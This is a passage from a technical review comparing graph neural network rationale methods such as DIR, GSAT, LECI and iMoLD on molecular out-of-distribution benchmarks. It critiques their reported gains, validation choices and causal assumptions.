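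Both benchmarks are hard for ordinary networks. On GOOD-HIV, ROC-AUC falls from 82.8% on familiar molecules to 69.6% under the scaffold covariate shift, and from 83.7% to 59.9% under the size shift. On the strict IC50 data, it falls by about 18 points for new assays, 18 for new scaffolds and 25 for new sizes. The DrugOOD paper tested five methods for handling shifts, none designed for graphs, and found no clear improvement over ordinary training.

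### Choosing the final model

A network changes throughout training, and researchers usually keep the version that does best on a validation set. The validation molecules can resemble the training data or come from a separate shifted group. DrugOOD uses a shifted group to decide when to stop training and to choose settings, while Gui and colleagues report results for both kinds of validation set.

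The choice of data used to select the model version can matter more than the method. Under the size concept shift of GOOD-HIV, ordinary training scores 88.1% on familiar molecules, compared with 80.9% on a random split, presumably because the network uses the planted link between size and activity. On the shifted test molecules, the version selected on shifted data scores 63.3%. The version selected on familiar data scores only 44.8%, which means it ranks inactive compounds above active ones more often than not.

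DIR did much better in this test, with 68.3% and 72.6% for the two choices. It scored 79.2% on familiar molecules and 79.4% on a random split, so it apparently gained nothing from the size shortcut. This is good evidence that DIR can avoid a shortcut in real molecules, although the researchers had to plant the shortcut. But under the covariate shift in size, DIR scored 57.1%, below the 59.9% of ordinary training. Gui and colleagues suggest that recombining parts of the training molecules doesn't produce new kinds of molecules.

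A model that has learned very little can also score high under the size concept shift. *Learning Invariant Molecular Representation in Latent Discrete Space* (2023) includes results for DisC, a method that tries to learn the shortcut first and separate it out. DisC scored 74.1% under the size concept shift but 49.3%, no better than guessing, under the size covariate shift.

Tuning also complicates the comparisons, because specialized methods get more attempts than ordinary training. For each specialized method, Gui and colleagues try three to eight values of its own settings, which ordinary training lacks, and keep the best on validation data. They conclude that, even with this advantage, existing methods improve generalization "but not significantly". The DrugOOD paper cites a similar finding for images, where carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best specialized methods.

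### Small gains on Molhiv

The original papers on DIR and GSAT both used Molhiv with its standard scaffold split. Wu and colleagues reported a ROC-AUC of 77.05% for DIR and 76.20% for ordinary training. The difference of 0.85 points is smaller than ordinary training's standard deviation of 1.14. When Miao and colleagues tested DIR, they got 76.34%, slightly below the 76.69% of a plain GIN.

GSAT's result depends on the underlying network:

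| Network | Ordinary training | GSAT | GSAT from a trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 76.7 ± 1.3 | 76.5 ± 1.5 | 76.2 ± 1.4 |
| PNA | 78.9 ± 1.0 | 80.2 ± 0.7 | 80.7 ± 1.0 |

GSAT makes no real difference with GIN but gains 1.3 points with PNA. Over ten runs each, that gain is about three times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Replacing GIN with PNA raises the score by 2.2 points without any rationale. These results support a general gain in accuracy less well than they support Miao and colleagues' more modest claim that a model can offer a rationale without losing accuracy.

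Miao and colleagues also tested PNA on five smaller molecular datasets from the Open Graph Benchmark, with labels for inhibition of an enzyme (molbace), passage through the blood–brain barrier (molbbbp), toxicity in clinical trials (molclintox), toxicity in laboratory assays (moltox21) and side effects (molsider).

| Dataset | Ordinary PNA | GSAT | GSAT from a trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| molbace | 73.5 ± 3.0 | 77.4 ± 2.4 | 73.6 ± 1.6 |
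| molbbbp | 67.2 ± 1.3 | 69.2 ± 1.1 | 66.3 ± 0.8 |
| molclintox | 86.7 ± 2.3 | 87.8 ± 2.4 | 89.3 ± 1.7 |
| moltox21 | 75.1 ± 0.6 | 75.0 ± 0.7 | 75.7 ± 0.5 |
| molsider | 56.5 ± 1.9 | 57.6 ± 1.2 | 59.2 ± 1.0 |

On each of the five datasets, at least one of the two versions of GSAT beats ordinary training, but neither version does so on all five. Only four of the ten differences are gains larger than the standard deviation of ordinary training. The better version also depends on the dataset, and a user would have to choose one without knowing the test scores. For example, GSAT from scratch is much better on molbace, while GSAT from a trained network is better on molsider.

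### Using environment labels in LECI

The methods discussed so far don't use information about where each molecule came from. *Joint Learning of Label and Environment Causal Independence for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) argues that researchers can often get this information easily, since a simple program can group molecules by scaffold or size. Its model, LECI, uses these groups as environment labels.

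LECI starts from a selector and a predictor like GSAT's, with randomly sampled edges, and adds two more networks. One is trained to predict the environment from the rationale, and the other to predict the label from the rest of the molecule. The selector is trained to make both fail. Making the first fail should remove shortcuts from the rationale, and making the second fail should bring the causal atoms into it.

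The first goal amounts to minimizing the mutual information between the environment $E$ and the rationale $G_S$. If $L_E$ is the lowest average loss that any network can reach when identifying the environment from the rationale, then

$$I(E;G_S) = H(E) - L_E.$$

Suppose half of the molecules come from each of two laboratories, so that $H(E)$ is 1 bit. If a ring occurs in only one laboratory's compounds, the network can use it to identify the source with no loss, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If a nitro group is equally common in both laboratories' compounds, the network can't use it to tell them apart, so the loss is 1 bit and the mutual information is zero.

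The LECI paper proves that the two goals together identify the causal subgraph. The proof assumes that the causal subgraph is independent of the environment and that the rest of the molecule is related to the environment. Both assumptions can fail in chemistry. If nitro groups occur in 60% of one laboratory's compounds and 20% of the other's, their presence gives about 0.12 bits of information about the laboratory, and LECI penalizes selecting them even if they cause the label. LECI does not apply this penalty to a ring that is equally common in both laboratories' compounds, whether or not the ring affects the label.

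The second goal can push shortcuts into the rationale, and so can CAL's loss on the complement. LECI's theorem handles this case by giving priority to the environment goal. In training, the balance between the two goals depends on two weights that the user sets.

The results below are ROC-AUC on shifted test molecules. "Familiar" and "shifted" refer to the validation data used to choose the final model. The DrugOOD columns are for new assays in the IC50 data.

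| Method | HIV scaffold, familiar | HIV scaffold, shifted | HIV size, familiar | HIV size, shifted | DrugOOD, familiar | DrugOOD, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.6 ± 1.3 | 70.4 ± 1.2 | 61.7 ± 2.5 | 57.3 ± 1.1 | 70.0 ± 0.2 | 72.2 ± 0.2 |
| DIR | 65.8 ± 1.7 | 68.6 ± 3.7 | 59.7 ± 1.6 | 60.9 ± 0.5 | 67.3 ± 0.7 | 69.7 ± 0.7 |
| GSAT | 71.6 ± 3.6 | 71.4 ± 1.4 | 60.9 ± 1.0 | 60.6 ± 1.2 | 71.0 ± 0.5 | 72.3 ± 0.5 |
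| CIGA | 66.3 ± 2.9 | 71.5 ± 1.3 | 58.2 ± 3.8 | 62.6 ± 1.8 | 67.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 0.6 |
| LECI | 74.0 ± 0.7 | 74.4 ± 1.7 | 64.8 ± 2.6 | 65.4 ± 1.8 | 72.7 ± 0.5 | 73.5 ± 0.2 |

LECI is the only one of these methods that beats ordinary training in every column, and most of its gains are larger than the variation between runs. CIGA beats ordinary training on GOOD-HIV only if shifted validation data are available.

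Part of LECI's advantage over DIR, GSAT and CIGA comes from using environment labels, which those methods do not use. General methods that also use these labels come closer to LECI. With shifted validation data, DANN scores 72.3% on the scaffold split, 2.2 points below LECI, and IRM scores 72.7% on DrugOOD, 0.8 points below LECI.

It is also unclear which part of LECI helps on molecules. The two extra networks were harder to train on real data, so the researchers weakened their influence there. In an ablation on synthetic motif graphs of different sizes, accuracy was 65% with neither network, 54% with only the label network, 39% with only the environment network, and 71% with both. If the same holds for molecules, a user who balances the two networks badly could get lower accuracy than with neither.

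In Azzolin and colleagues' 2025 study of faithfulness, LECI was only slightly more accurate than an ordinary GIN on DrugOOD's strict data.

### MoleOOD and iMoLD

MoleOOD, a 2022 method for molecules, infers environments instead of taking them as input, then looks for substructures whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. As explained earlier, data without environment labels can't always reveal the true environments, so the method can fail even with unlimited data.

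iMoLD, the model in *Learning Invariant Molecular Representation in Latent Discrete Space*, gives up selecting a subgraph. It processes a molecule as follows:

1. A graph network gives each atom $v$ a vector $h_v$.
2. The model finds the closest vector in a learned list, called a codebook, and adds it to $h_v$. The codebook contains a limited number of vectors, which should discourage overfitting, while the original $h_v$ preserves detail.
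3. A second graph network gives every component of every atom's vector a score between 0 and 1.
4. Multiplying the vectors by these scores and pooling them gives the part used for prediction. Multiplying by one minus the scores gives the remainder.
5. The model attaches the remainder of another molecule to the first part. A small network then has to recover the first part from the combination.

Step 5 resembles the swaps in DIR and GREA but doesn't use the label, so the same procedure works for classification and regression. Another penalty keeps the average score near a value the user sets.

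The scores in step 3 don't define a rationale in the sense used for the other models. iMoLD might keep 40% of the nitrogen's components and 60% of the chlorine's, and each component already contains information about neighbouring atoms, so a chemist couldn't tell from the scores which group mattered.

The iMoLD paper reports the best result on 16 of 18 datasets from GOOD and DrugOOD, with ten runs on each. The next table gives its results for the size splits of the two larger GOOD datasets, ZINC and PCBA. The ZINC figures are average errors, so lower is better. The PCBA figures are average precision in percent, a metric that suits data with few positives, and higher is better.

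| Method | ZINC, covariate | ZINC, concept | PCBA, covariate | PCBA, concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.232 ± 0.007 | 0.133 ± 0.009 | 17.8 ± 0.5 | 15.6 ± 0.6 |
| DIR | 0.458 ± 0.041 | 0.315 ± 0.123 | 16.0 ± 1.1 | 16.8 ± 1.2 |
| GSAT | 0.210 ± 0.010 | 0.104 ± 0.003 | 17.6 ± 0.4 | 13.5 ± 0.9 |
| GREA | 0.210 ± 0.008 | 0.127 ± 0.004 | 17.1 ± 1.0 | 13.8 ± 1.2 |
| MoleOOD | 0.347 ± 0.037 | 0.228 ± 0.218 | 12.6 ± 0.6 | 10.3 ± 0.4 |
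| iMoLD | 0.186 ± 0.014 | 0.103 ± 0.007 | 18.0 ± 0.7 | 18.2 ± 1.1 |

GSAT and GREA reduce the error on ZINC under all four shifts, including the two scaffold shifts not in the table. GSAT's reductions are much larger than the variation between runs. On PCBA, however, both methods do worse than ordinary training under all four shifts. iMoLD improves on ordinary training in every column, though only very slightly on PCBA's covariate shift.

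DIR's errors on ZINC are about twice those of ordinary training. Even on a random split, which has no distribution shift, Gui and colleagues found an error of 0.66 for DIR and 0.12 for ordinary training. The method therefore fails at this regression task in general, and the sigmoid in its joint score may again be part of the reason.

MoleOOD also does badly on both datasets. The iMoLD paper suggests that environments are harder to infer when a dataset has hundreds of thousands of molecules or many separate tasks.

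### The same data in two papers

Results for the same method can vary widely between papers. The iMoLD paper and Chen and colleagues' GALA paper both reported results on DrugOOD's EC50 data in 2023. A dash means a paper didn't include the method. Chen and colleagues left out DIR because they regard GREA as a more sophisticated variant of it.

| Method | Assay, iMoLD paper | Assay, GALA paper | Scaffold, iMoLD paper | Scaffold, GALA paper | Size, iMoLD paper | Size, GALA paper |
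|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.4 ± 2.9 | 76.4 ± 1.6 | 65.0 ± 1.3 | 64.6 ± 1.3 | 65.1 ± 0.4 | 61.6 ± 1.5 |
| DIR | 65.8 ± 2.9 | – | 63.8 ± 3.2 | – | 61.6 ± 4.2 | – |
| GSAT | 73.8 ± 2.6 | 76.1 ± 2.0 | 64.3 ± 0.6 | 63.6 ± 1.4 | 62.7 ± 1.8 | 61.1 ± 0.7 |
| GREA | 74.2 ± 1.5 | 66.9 ± 7.5 | 64.5 ± 0.8 | 63.1 ± 2.2 | 62.8 ± 1.5 | 59.2 ± 1.4 |
| MoleOOD | 72.7 ± 1.5 | 61.5 ± 2.2 | 65.7 ± 1.5 | 62.1 ± 1.9 | 65.5 ± 1.2 | 58.7 ± 1.7 |
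| CIGA | 69.2 ± 5.8 | 75.0 ± 2.5 | 67.3 ± 1.4 | 65.4 ± 1.2 | 65.7 ± 0.8 | 64.1 ± 1.1 |
| iMoLD | 77.5 ± 1.7 | – | 67.8 ± 0.9 | – | 67.1 ± 0.9 | – |
| GALA | – | 77.6 ± 2.9 | – | 66.3 ± 0.5 | – | 64.3 ± 1.2 |

On the assay split, ordinary training scores 67.4% in one paper and 76.4% in the other. GREA and MoleOOD beat it by 7 and 5 points in the first paper but trail it by 10 and 15 points in the second. These differences are too large to be explained by random seeds. Chen and colleagues gave every method the same GIN and selector design, so the network, tuning or data preparation may explain the disagreement.

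The weak baseline also makes iMoLD's gain on this split hard to interpret. iMoLD leads ordinary training by 10 points in its own paper, but its score of 77.5% is only about one point above ordinary training in the GALA paper. GALA's lead there is also about one point, which is less than the variation between runs.

The scaffold and size results are more consistent. CIGA beats ordinary training in all four comparisons, by 0.6 to 2.5 points, while GSAT and GREA fall below it in all four. GALA gains 1.7 points for new scaffolds and 2.6 for new sizes.

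Chen and colleagues also ran the methods on DrugOOD's Ki data, which measure how tightly a compound binds. Across the six EC50 and Ki splits, GREA scored lower than ordinary training on all six and GSAT on five. A plain selector and predictor, trained only on the prediction loss, scored lower on four. Splitting the model into a selector and a predictor therefore doesn't by itself improve accuracy on these molecules, although it helped on Chen and colleagues' synthetic graphs when the cause was stronger than the shortcut.

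The baseline is much more consistent for IC50, where ordinary training scores between 71.6% and 72.2% on the assay split in the DrugOOD, iMoLD and LECI papers. In the iMoLD paper, DIR, GSAT and GREA score 0.8 to 4.6 points below ordinary training across the assay, scaffold and size splits. iMoLD itself improves on ordinary training by half a point or less.

The results tabulated here also leave out standard classifiers, such as a random forest, that use molecular fingerprints (lists of the small fragments a molecule contains), and networks first trained on a large collection of other molecules. A chemist would want both comparisons, since a gain of one or two points over a GIN trained from scratch doesn't show that a rationale model is the best choice for new compounds.

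### Properties of the whole molecule

Some of these results are disappointing because a model can't find a causal subgraph when the property depends on the whole molecule.

Miao and colleagues use solubility as an example of a property for which a particular group is responsible, but the earlier comparison of ethanol and decanol suggests that the carbon chain matters as well as the OH group. Suppose the logarithm of solubility rises by 2 for an OH group and falls by 0.5 for each carbon. Ethanol, with two carbons, scores 1, and decanol, with ten, scores −3. Any part of decanol that keeps the OH group but leaves out some of the carbons scores too high.

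All atoms can contribute to the solubility score in GOOD-ZINC, which is calculated by combining an estimate of how a molecule divides between oil and water with penalties for large rings and for being hard to synthesize. GSAT's clear gain on this dataset is therefore unlikely to come from isolating a small part of the molecule that determines the score. Randomly dropping edges may instead be good regularization for this task. The published comparison gives errors only on shifted molecules, so it doesn't rule out that GSAT also fits the score better on familiar ones.

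The benchmarks assume that some molecular features should not determine the label. Gui and colleagues treat scaffold and size this way, and *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* does the same for scaffolds in predicting HIV inhibition. But the DrugOOD paper notes that molecules with different scaffolds often have quite different properties. A scaffold can affect a molecule's properties by holding the active groups in the right positions. When it does, a method that removes all information about the scaffold also removes part of the cause.

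In DrugOOD's assay split, the model receives the compound but not the protein it was tested on, and different assays can have different targets. A group that binds strongly to one protein may not bind to another, so the same subgraph can be a reason for "active" in one assay and irrelevant in the next. In that case, no subgraph has a stable relation to the label across assays, and the model lacks the information about the target that it needs to predict the label.

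According to *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression*, the ReactionOOD benchmark has six regression datasets on reaction rates, with shifts in structure, conditions and mechanism. Some of the datasets vary temperature and pressure. A reaction's rate depends on these conditions as well as on the molecules, so a subgraph alone cannot determine it.

It is more reasonable to assume a causal subgraph for properties with a local cause, such as toxicity due to one reactive group. Even then, the benchmark would have to include molecules that have the group but lack the property, because the surrounding structure can block the group's effect.

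### Checking the selected atoms

Higher accuracy on shifted molecules doesn't show whether a model selected the right atoms. GOOD-HIV and DrugOOD record only each compound's activity, and the five smaller datasets that Miao and colleagues used don't mark a correct rationale either.

Mutag, Benzene and SynMol have expected rationales, but the experiments on them described earlier measured agreement with the marked atoms, not accuracy on unfamiliar scaffolds. The LECI paper shows subgraphs selected from both familiar and shifted data, and they match the expected motifs well. However, those examples are synthetic graphs, so they don't show what LECI selected on GOOD-HIV.

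SynMol, whose labels follow a known rule, could be adapted to test accuracy under shift and rationale selection together. Researchers could tie certain scaffolds to the positive label in the training data and break the link in the test data. They could then check whether the models that kept their accuracy were also the ones that selected the right atoms. Predicting these labels would still be easier than predicting drug activity, because the rule is exact and the causes are local.

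The chemical evidence for rationales on measured properties is weaker. In most of the examples from polymers, dyes and soluble compounds, the methods' developers proposed an explanation after seeing which atoms were selected. Such explanations are easy to find, since most chemical groups have some known effect on most properties.

A stronger check would be to have chemists mark the important atoms before seeing the model's choice, or to compare measurements for pairs of compounds that differ only in the selected group. If replacing a nitro group with hydrogen removed a compound's mutagenicity, that would be good evidence that the group matters in that compound. Researchers would still have to change the molecule in the model's input and rerun the selector to find out whether the model relied on the group.
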